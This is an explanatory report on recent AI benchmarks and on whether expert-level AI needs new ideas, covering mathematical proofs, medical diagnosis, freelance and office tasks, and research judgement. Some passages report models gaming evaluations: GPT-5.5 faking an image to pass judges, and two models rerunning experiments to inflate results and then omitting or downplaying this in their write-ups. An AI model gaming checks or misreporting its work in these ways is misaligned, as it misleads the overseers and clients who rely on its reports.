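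Much of the original length was therefore unnecessary. Alpöge later admitted that he had deliberately let the proof grow because he found large numbers funny. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) adds that the "250,000 pages" in Alpöge's announcement was a joke and that the written version was about 60,000 pages long.

### What is known about the methods

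Claude and Gemini are general models that people also use for programming and office work. The internal versions behind these proofs may have had much more training in mathematics, but the public accounts give few details. OpenAI has not released the model that wrote the October papers. Since o1, developers have trained such models by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and mathematics has an almost unlimited supply of these.

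Proof checkers also stop errors from building up. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculated that even a small error rate ruins a long chain of reasoning, and argued that expert-level AI would need a new kind of reasoner. At one mistake per 10,000 lines, the original Riemann proof would have contained more than 1,700 mistakes. But Lean rejects an invalid step, so the model can try again before building on it. This removes much of the problem without a new kind of reasoner, though only in subjects that have a checker.

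The systems also depend on what people have already formalised. The Riemann proof relies directly on Mathlib, which volunteers built over many years. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that every definition and smaller result in the library remains available to later users, so Lean becomes easier and faster to use as more people contribute. AI models benefit in the same way.

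DeepMind used a team of agents, OpenAI mostly used single prompts, and Alpöge had a long exchange with Claude, so no single way of organising the work seems essential. None of the three companies has announced a new principle of learning or reasoning behind the results. They could be keeping such a principle secret, but everything they have described fits existing methods: large general models, reinforcement learning, a lot of computation and automatic checking.

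This contradicts some recent expert predictions. According to Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Tao said in October 2026 that solving the Riemann hypothesis would take something beyond current AI, and that humans and AI together might make further progress around 2050. The proof appeared five weeks later. According to Williams, superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

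Zador compares the proof to Deep Blue's search through millions of chess positions, and writes that as far as mathematicians can tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics. He bases this partly on an automatically generated map of the proof, and warns that he is not a mathematician. Search alone can't explain the proof, because even for an argument of only 20 steps with ten options at each, a program examining 200 million possibilities a second, as Deep Blue did, would need more than 15,000 years to try them all. The model must also have been good at choosing which approaches to pursue, whether that skill came from human mathematics, its own practice or Alpöge.

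Tao had said in March that the problem would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Using theta lifts in place of repeated zeros looks like such a connection. If specialists confirm this once they understand the proof, a system built with present methods will have helped produce a significant new idea within a domain, which sceptics such as Collins doubt language models can do.

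### Solving and understanding

These results cover only part of what mathematicians do. People chose the famous targets and had already stated the problems precisely, and in other sciences stating a problem precisely can be a large part of the work. Most of the 4,000 problems that OpenAI tried remain unsolved. Williams raises the possibility that the intelligence needed to settle the Riemann hypothesis does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and that models might solve the hardest problems while struggling to plan a wedding.

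On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, often considered the highest honour in mathematics, published the statement *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for mathematicians' real goal, which is understanding. They said AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

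Tao (2026), one of the signatories, had warned a few days earlier that an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil it as a source of further advances. The problem is valuable largely for the ideas people develop while trying to solve it. Weather forecasting doesn't require a solution, because engineers and scientists already know from experience how well their simulations work.

Sanderson (2026) argues in *If math is more than proof* that proofs used to be a good measure of understanding because nobody could produce one without it. Now that AI can, he wants universities to give as much credit for what he calls a "motivated explanation" as they used to give for a new proof.

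Others think AI has already passed the important threshold. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) expects people to remember the proof as when it became clear that AI was ahead of them in what may be the hardest kind of thinking they do. De Toffoli and Duede ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go.

The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. There is a good case that the best systems are already superhuman at finding checkable proofs for some problems that someone else has chosen, though nobody has yet measured how reliably they beat specialists on new ones. The case is much weaker for choosing which questions to ask or explaining why an answer is true, but AI is starting to help with explanation. Sernau and colleagues also released a longer version of the Riemann proof, in about 300,000 lines,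 with notes to guide human readers.

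## Professional work: diagnosis, freelance projects and office tasks

A formal proof contains everything needed to check it, and a program can do the checking. Most professional work has neither advantage. Instructions are vague, a job can take days, and people disagree about whether the result is good. Some sceptics also argue that experts know a great deal they have never written down, so a model can't learn it from text. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge.

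*Depth Over Breadth* (2026), an essay by a computer scientist who consulted on accounting software, uses invoices to make the argument. An AI system can read the supplier's name, the date and the total, but a clerk entering the invoice in a company's books also needs an internal supplier code, a property code and the right account. These almost never appear on the invoice or in public training data. Past invoices are only a partial guide, because clerks code similar ones differently and rarely record their reasoning in the finished entry.

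The invoice example combines two problems. A company's list of accounts is written down, but outsiders can't see it, so a model only needs access. A clerk's feeling that a certain bill looks wrong may not be written anywhere, but it affects what the clerk does, and a model can learn from those actions. Go professionals can't fully explain why a move looks right either, yet AlphaGo's first network learned to predict many of their moves from examples.

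*Depth Over Breadth* proposes that AI handle routine invoices and pass the hard ones to an accountant, whose corrections then become training data. According to the essay, AI might in theory learn everything the expert knows, but new problems will keep appearing. Corrections have the same limit as human ratings, but in fields such as medicine a model could also learn from outcomes.

### Diagnosis from written cases and records

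Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, asks questions and orders tests, then commits to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file supplies only the facts requested. If a requested test isn't in the file, the model makes up a plausible result so that a missing result can't serve as a clue. Another model grades the diagnosis.

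| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, balanced setting | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO is a scaffold that makes one model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests and one checks for inconsistencies. The scaffold raised the accuracy of models from several companies by 11 percentage points on average, without any new principle of learning.

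The doctors were generalists from the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience, and they worked without colleagues, reference books or AI. Many of the cases were unusual, and a generalist would normally refer them to a specialist. Someone had already diagnosed every case correctly, since the journal could not have published it otherwise. The experiment therefore shows that AI beat generalists across a very wide range of diseases, a result that skill selection alone could produce. It does not show that AI would beat the right specialist on each disease.

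*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) included a test on real emergency patients' records. *Science* published the work in April 2026 under a title without the word "superhuman". According to Narang's *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, the model was OpenAI's o1-preview, so it was about a year and a half old at publication.

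Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an AI model competed with two experienced physicians, using only the health records available at the time. The medical reference service epocrates gives the results for 76 cases, in which other doctors graded the diagnoses without knowing who had made them. At triage, when staff know least about a patient, the model was right or nearly right in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for the physicians.

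That is 51 patients for the model and 42 for the better physician. A lead of nine patients over one of two doctors is little evidence of how the model compares with the best emergency physicians. The test also covered only reasoning from text, as the researchers caution, so it left out what a doctor learns from looking at the patient.

Newer models have a larger lead in primary care. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared physicians with five AI systems on 150 cases. Anthropic's Opus scored 90.3 out of 100 for choosing tests, compared with 66.9 for the physicians, and 86.6 for initial treatment, compared with their 61.2. Google's Gemini scored only 62.9 for treatment, so the size of the lead depends heavily on the model.

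The same study also counted bad answers, which matter more to patients than a high average. The physicians' answers were rated poor or very poor in 20.7% of the 150 cases (about 31), compared with 4.7% (about seven) for Opus. This is some evidence against the idea that models with high averages make serious mistakes more often than physicians do, though the study used ordinary physicians and not leading specialists.

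### Live patients

Real patients don't sort the relevant facts from the irrelevant ones before they see a doctor. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 patients at a Boston clinic chat by text with AMIE, a Google system, up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with no extra medical training. A doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons.

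Eight weeks later, the researchers took each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. It was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90% of cases, and in the top three in 75%. Three clinicians then rated AMIE's lists and treatment plans against those of the staff who had seen the patients, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the staff's plans as more practical and cost-effective.

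The comparison is imperfect because the staff received AMIE's conversation and list of diagnoses before the appointment and could also examine the patient. The staff were attending physicians, trainees and nurse practitioners. The study excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints. The final diagnosis came from clinicians' notes, so a correct diagnosis from AMIE would not count if every clinician missed it.

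MAI-DxO diagnosed the journal cases at lower cost than the doctors did, while AMIE's plans for live patients were less cost-effective than the staff's. One likely reason is that MAI-DxO had a role for saving money and could estimate the price of each test, while AMIE had only a conversation to work from. If so, AMIE did worse largely because it lacked information about what was practical at that clinic.

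### Office tasks judged blind

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to 44 occupations, from lawyers and nurses to film editors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into tasks, each with a request, any files it required and the finished product. The tasks took them about seven hours. Other members of the same occupation then compared the professional's work with a model's, without being told which was which, and chose the better one or declared a tie. Some may have guessed from the writing style.

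In the first results, from autumn 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. By April 2026 the figure for GPT-5.5 was 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead listed scores from a version of the test that rates models on a scale like the one used in chess. These ratings show which model is better, but not how often a model beats a professional.

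Some of the gain may come from practising for the test. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reports that extra training improved an experimental GPT-5's score, which supports the reply that models can learn professional work through practice. But 220 of the tasks are public. Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI, has extended the test with tasks developers have not seen. Grok 4.6 scored 86.0% on the public tasks and 61.8% on Mercor's extended test, while Fable 5 scored 78.6% on the public tasks and 65.3% on the extended test.

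Of the five models Mercor lists, Fable 5 had the lowest score on the public tasks and the highest on the extended test. Mercor's tasks may be harder, but greater difficulty alone would not obviously move a model from last to first. The other models' public scores therefore probably reflect some familiarity with this kind of task.

Even a good model saves less time than you would expect from its speed, because somebody has to judge its work. Professionals needed an average of 404 minutes to do one of the public tasks and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 worked about 90 times faster than a person, but only 39% of its attempts were good enough. Reviewing every attempt and redoing the failures would take about 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 355 minutes per task, 12% less than doing the task without a model. At an 85% success rate, this would take about 170 minutes.

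### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses longer jobs that people had been paid to do. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers through the website Upwork and bought samples of their past work. They added some projects from elsewhere and filtered the total down to 240, including animations, architectural plans, product designs and video games. Each project comes with the client's brief, the necessary files and the freelancer's finished work. The average project took 29 hours and cost $633.

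Three trained evaluators compare an AI agent's work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%, or six projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, or about 99 projects, roughly twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

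Part of the rise came from giving the agents more resources and feedback, which counts as present methods but isn't an improvement in the underlying models. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. By mid-2026, Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files and sending work back for revision.

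Human evaluators are still necessary. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for older models matched that of human evaluators. The judge then passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, while people passed it on only 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, which did not match the crude 3D model it had made. A judge would have to open the 3D file to notice. If developers used such a judge to provide rewards in training, they would reward convincing fakes as well as good work.

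### What it means to match one professional

Both tests compare a model's work with that of one competent person who did the job in the ordinary way. A freelancer who charges $633 for 29 hours earns about $22 an hour. Pay varies too much between countries to measure skill precisely, but freelancers at this rate are unlikely to be the world's leading architects and animators. A model could pass every project in the Remote Labor Index and still be far worse than the best people in each field.

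GPT-5.5's 84.9% on GDPval is about what a client could achieve by hiring six ordinary professionals and keeping the best result. If seven equally good professionals do the same task, each has a one in seven chance of producing the best piece, so the best of any six will beat the seventh person's work six times in seven, or 86% of the time. The score is impressive, but a group could reach it without anyone exceptional, so it is further from the top than it sounds.

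This calculation ignores ties, which count in the model's favour. Inconsistent grading has the opposite effect, because it pulls every score towards an even split and can hide a larger lead. GDPval's human graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index agreed much more often, but they were mostly separating acceptable from unacceptable work, and spent about 11 minutes on each comparison. Separating excellent from very good work is harder, and the researchers expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex.

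Patwardhan and colleagues point out that GDPval has no fixed maximum, since they could replace the human work used as the baseline with output from stronger and stronger models. To compare AI with the best experts, they would need a baseline of work by several acknowledged leaders in each occupation. The medical studies compared AI with generalists, emergency physicians and clinic staff, so they don't compare it with the best experts either. A fair test would give each case to a leading specialist in that disease, who could consult colleagues and reference books as usual.

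### Missing knowledge, reliability or context

The first agents tested on the Remote Labor Index rarely failed for lack of subtle expertise. Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. One video lasted eight seconds when the client wanted eight minutes, and a house looked different from one view to the next. The researchers attribute many failures to the agents' inability to check their own visual work. The second agent, which acts as a client, partly remedies this, and the Center for AI Safety found that it improved the results.

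GPT-5 had similar problems with office tasks. More than half of its PDF files contained stray black squares, which disappeared when Patwardhan and colleagues told the model to convert each page to an image and inspect it. With these instructions and a better scaffold, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The model already had the ability but did not use it reliably. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 3% of their ratings were "catastrophic", meaning the work would have been harmful or dangerously wrong in real use.

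Longer tasks don't always lead to more failures. On GDPval, models won less often as tasks got longer, which fits the idea behind METR's time horizons. On the Remote Labor Index, agents did not succeed less often on projects that had taken humans longer. In mid-2026, the agents still couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game, but they finished in minutes some digital art and programming jobs that would take a person hours. These failures seem to come more from gaps in particular skills, especially hearing and seeing, than from small errors accumulating over many steps.

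Missing context also causes failures. Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out what the task required. That model is more than a year old, but Epoch AI found a similar shortfall in November 2026, when none of six newer models met Epoch's standard for employees on tasks from its own work.

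The main results of both tests largely avoid this problem. The professionals who had done the work supplied the instructions and files, and reviewers made sure that nothing important was missing. OpenAI left out tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge, private software or conversation with other people. The Remote Labor Index has no projects that involve working in a team or talking to the client. The scores therefore provide almost no evidence about the invoice clerk's kind of expertise.

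A lack of context doesn't by itself mean that AI needs a new principle of learning. A company could give an agent its files, years of past decisions and permission to ask colleagues questions, which is roughly what it gives a new employee. The agent could keep notes, as models did when they improved at Earthborne Rangers. If it still fell well short of the company's best people after a year of corrections, that would be much stronger evidence for the sceptics than its failure to guess an account code it had never seen.

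## Research judgement: choosing questions and inventing methods

Scientists have to decide which questions deserve years of work, notice which results matter, and sometimes invent new concepts or methods. Sceptics cite these abilities most often when they argue that AI needs a conceptual breakthrough. The recent proofs in mathematics are weak evidence about AI's ability to choose questions, because people had already posed the problems. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) warns that even when a prompt is generic, human expertise may have gone into choosing the problem, training the model or verifying the solution.

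### Normal science and revolutions

The philosopher Thomas Kuhn distinguished "normal science", in which researchers solve puzzles within a framework they all accept, from revolutions, in which they replace the framework. Scientists spend most of their time on normal science. Puzzles they can't solve, which Kuhn called anomalies, accumulate until somebody proposes a new framework that explains them.

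Mitchell's *AI Is Great at “Normal Science,” but Breakthroughs Still Belong to People* reports the views of Keith McCormick, who builds predictive models for businesses. McCormick thinks today's AI systems excel at normal science but probably can't make the creative leaps behind revolutions. He also expects AI research to need a revolution, because anomalies are building up, such as models that forget earlier parts of a conversation or reason badly about space.

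The first claim is hard to test because revolutions are rare. Most leading chemists never start one, so a system could be better than all of them at nearly everything they do without having shown that it could start a revolution. The second claim depends on whether the anomalies last. The ARC-AGI puzzles once looked like a good example, but models built by familiar methods have now largely solved the second version.

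*Sutton's Big World Hypothesis*, an essay prompted by one of Richard Sutton's talks, predicts that AI will reach a professional level at research but not become superhuman. It argues that language models learn what is common in their data, where a truly new idea is rare or absent. Its example is attention, the mechanism at the centre of the transformer, which it says came from an insight into the problem and not from trying many designs.

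But an idea's rarity in human data doesn't always prevent AI from finding it. AlphaGo's search found its famous move against Lee Sedol even though people would almost never play it. Kilov (2026) argues in *Emergence is Overrated* that human breakthroughs may happen in a similar way. On this theory, people produce many ideas without reliably knowing which are good, then keep and develop the few that turn out to be useful.

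Kilov's main evidence is the "equal-odds rule", the idea that each of a person's works has roughly the same chance of being a hit. Large studies have found that a scientist's most influential paper is equally likely to come at any point in their sequence of papers. If experience taught scientists to recognise great ideas in advance, we might expect their best papers to come late. Under the rule, people have more hits by producing more work.

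The rule doesn't show that judgement is unimportant. It compares a person's works with one another, so some scientists could still have much better odds than others. It also counts finished works, and by then the scientist has discarded many worse ideas.

Producing more ideas also makes judging them harder. Suppose one idea in 1,000 is good, and a judge classifies 90% of good ideas and 90% of bad ones correctly. Out of 1,000 ideas, the judge will probably accept the good one, along with about 100 bad ones. A proof checker solves this problem in mathematics because it rejects every invalid proof. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question that scientific agents raise for policymakers and research funders. The Big World essay concedes that a thousand copies of a good AI researcher might find remarkable ideas by covering more ground,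 and considers the question open.

Kilov also doubts that people are as good at abstract thinking as critics of AI suppose. In one classic study, students read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. Only 3 of 15 came up with the equivalent solution, aiming several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, without a hint. This is a good reply to anyone who says that AI lacks an ability ordinary people use every day, but it is weaker when the comparison is with the best scientists. Kilov accepts that some of them have unified distant subjects with one idea.

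### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI directly tested whether AI agents could invent a better way to train language models after pretraining. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time, a strong older method to beat and no internet access.

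On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But the method slowed training, and at equal training times the part of it that counted achieved only 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Epoch AI's full report gives a figure of 2% for Fable 5, which Owen and Bye treat as no improvement.

Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs. If scores vary at random with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the method's true average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol left its reruns out of its write-up entirely.

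Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the SDPO paper but still did not match its results. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but gave up after several disappointing experiments. So some of the difficulty is in getting a new method to work, even when someone else has already thought of it.

The experiment covered only one invention, and the human work used for comparison was a published success. Other researchers have presumably spent similar budgets on ideas that failed and went unpublished, so a typical expert given the same task might also have fallen well short. Anthropic had limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so its result may understate what the company's models can do.

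### Answering an open research question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a broader task with no score to improve. They used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. The first was how the "personas" that language models adopt are structured and controlled, and the second was how to detect when the data a model receives no longer match the data it was built for.

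An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 for the model, further credits for experiments and full web access. The original papers' authors graded the agents' papers on the conference's six-point scale, giving the first a 2 ("reject") and the second a 1 ("strong reject").

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without human help, although most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors. The agents' first hypotheses were also good, and the original authors recognised some of their own early ideas among them.

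When the agents tested those hypotheses, they used small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, got weak results and dropped their most ambitious ideas within the first ten hours. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried and rejected six approaches in 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no good solution of this kind existed. Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

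A separate AI reviewer never recommended accepting the drafts in about fifteen rounds of revision. It pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later identified. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when the papers needed better experiments or a fresh start. The reviewer's criticism might be encouraging for present methods, because developers could use a good AI reviewer to provide rewards in training. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

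Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. Sol found a more realistic dataset, but spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and produced another paper with no new contribution.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, were on the research team, and they acknowledge in their newsletter, Normal Tech, that their known views could have influenced the study. They recruited collaborators who disagreed with them and published the reviews. But scores of 1 and 2 with such specific criticisms are hard to attribute to bias alone. The agents' papers fell short of a good conference paper, which is well below the best work in the field.

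It is less clear how much we can infer from this about AI's limits. Kirgis and colleagues support their account of the agents' inflexibility with Epoch AI's July finding that models did not improve at an unfamiliar board game, but within months newer models did improve at it.

### Choosing between proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested research judgement separately from engineering. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. At first, the researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

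The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher scored the proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would make the same choice 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and the others ranged from about 41% to just above 50%. With so few pairs, a model guessing at random would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even Fable 5 was barely better than chance.

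The gap arose partly because models focused on how well each proposal answered its question, though Baig and colleagues had told them not to. Each proposal's prompt was written as a question, such as how to anticipate an attack nobody has designed a test for. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs from different questions, much closer to the human figure. Its score also rose from 48% to 60% when it had more computing time to reason.

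Newer models have not continued this improvement. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. Evidently, models can improve on general benchmarks without improving at this kind of judgement.

However, *TASTE* measures agreement with people, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. The researchers were also fairly junior, and one reader of *TASTE* calculated that they spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. The reader thought this was too little time for either people or models to form a considered opinion.

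An earlier test, *TastyBench*, avoided human opinion by asking models to predict how quickly papers would gather citations. Models did badly at this too, but *TastyBench* suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of good research. A fashionable paper can gather them quickly even if it is unimportant.

### Working as a research organisation's staff

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to human staff. Mantell and Stewart report that there were 11 tasks. In October the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the available marks.

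In November Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by humans.

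A model can earn most of the marks and still fall short, because a report can get every figure right but miss the finding that makes it worth publishing. A model that prefers its own work to better work is also likely to have trouble improving it. Epoch AI's standard is the work of a good employee, so these results put the models some way below the best researchers on this kind of work.

### Where AI researchers already do well

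Results inside AI companies look much better. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

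People chose these tasks, and probably chose ones they thought an agent could do. The tasks were also short, so they show little about long projects, in which uncorrected mistakes build up. OpenAI's researchers can step in when an agent goes wrong, but Kirgis and colleagues left theirs alone for six days. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of 30 November reports that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but that people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

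The best result for automated researchers comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026). AI agents at Anthropic tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is evidence of AI outdoing specialists at inventing methods, but the failures were already well understood and measurable, so the agents did not have to decide what the problem was or what would count as progress.

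Agents also do well in speedruns, contests to train a small network to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Prime Intellect gave agents a training program that needed 3,290 steps and told them that a better method existed. Kirgis and colleagues list this experiment among those in which agents have outperformed human experts. But knowing that a better method exists is an advantage, because a researcher at the frontier can spend months looking for one that doesn't exist.

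Many of the improvements in these contests are small. According to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got most of their gains on an image-recognition speedrun by shortening the training schedule. Fable went further and set a new record. People have contributed some of the deeper ideas. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* cites Muon, a new way of adjusting a network's weights, which cut the training time in a well-known speedrun by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes.

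The same post describes an AI system whose version of a piece of code used in AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, ran more than 15% faster than the best human versions. The engineers who set the task called its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". A system can therefore be superhuman at a research task without a new idea, if the best people have the right idea but don't carry it out perfectly.

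### What separates the successes from the failures

Most of the successes were on tasks with a reliable measure of progress. An agent could propose a change, run the program and keep the change if the score improved, so it needed little judgement about what was good. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had to decide what evidence would answer the question, and they often decided badly, while the TASTE models had nothing to measure.

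But a measure isn't enough by itself, since the agents that tried to match SDPO had one too. The amount of compute each attempt needed probably also made a difference. With 3,000 GPU-hours, a researcher can do only 100 training runs if each takes 30 GPU-hours, but 6,000 if each takes half a GPU-hour. With few runs, the researcher has to judge which ideas are promising instead of testing them all, and random variation in the scores can easily hide a real improvement or create a false one. Variation and selection work well when trying an idea takes little compute and the result is clear.

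This could keep people necessary even if they do only a small part of the work. Kapoor and Narayanan make this point in Normal Tech with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about processes that speed up only in part. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If AI does 80% of the work a hundred times as fast and people do the other 20% at their usual speed, the whole project goes only about 4.8 times as fast.

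None of this shows that better judgement needs a new principle of learning. Developers could train models on experts' choices between proposals or, to surpass the experts, on the results of carrying the proposals out. AI experiments can supply such results within days or weeks, but a biologist may wait years to find out whether a line of research was worth starting. If developers can train judgement this way, models' judgement about AI research should improve sooner than their judgement about most other sciences.

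### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis has proposed a test of the rarest kind of scientific judgement. Developers would train a model only on what people knew before Albert Einstein's papers of 1905, then see whether it could produce them. In those papers, Einstein proposed that light behaves as if it comes in packets, attributed the jittering of tiny particles in water to the motion of molecules, and gave up the idea that time passes at the same rate for everyone. A model that reached the same ideas could not have copied them, and we already know that they were important.

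The test would be difficult to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1905 than developers use for training today, so a model might fail because it was generally weak rather than unoriginal. Its builders could check for this by first giving it ordinary physics problems of the period. They would also have to remove every modern preface, footnote and wrongly dated scan, since one sentence about relativity could give the answer away. Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained the small Ranke-4B models only on historical text, but the earliest cut-off is 1913, and they built the models to help people study the past.

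The wording of the question also matters, because asking whether time might pass differently for a moving observer would give away the hardest step. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had already worked out much of the mathematics of special relativity, so the judges would have to decide how much of Einstein's new interpretation a model must supply. A fair test would require the model to choose its best theory itself, rather than produce 10,000 theories and leave a modern physicist to pick out relativity.

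Almost every physicist alive in 1905 would also have failed this test, so a model's failure would be weak evidence that AI falls short of today's leading physicists. Success would be strong evidence that present methods can produce a revolutionary idea, provided the developers had used no new principle to train the model.

Testing models on a series of smaller discoveries would be more informative than testing them on a single famous one, because it would show how often they succeed. Epoch AI's SDPO experiment is already a test of this kind, with a cut-off months rather than a century before the present. It also shows how quickly such tests expire, since the next generation of models had already been trained on information about the discovery. Owen and Bye plan to repeat the experiment with more inventions.

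## Whether the gains so far needed new ideas

The history of AI is evidence about how often progress needs a new idea. If most of the improvement so far came from more computing power and small refinements, more of the same might take AI past the best experts. If it came from a few rare ideas, progress could stall until someone has another.

### Computing power, data and algorithms

Researchers often measure AI progress in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently developers use it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, spending on computing power grows 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third. Together, these multiply effective compute by about 11 each year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 45% of that growth and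 computing power for the rest. Buying more chips requires no new principle of learning, so the disagreement is mostly about whether the better algorithms required one.

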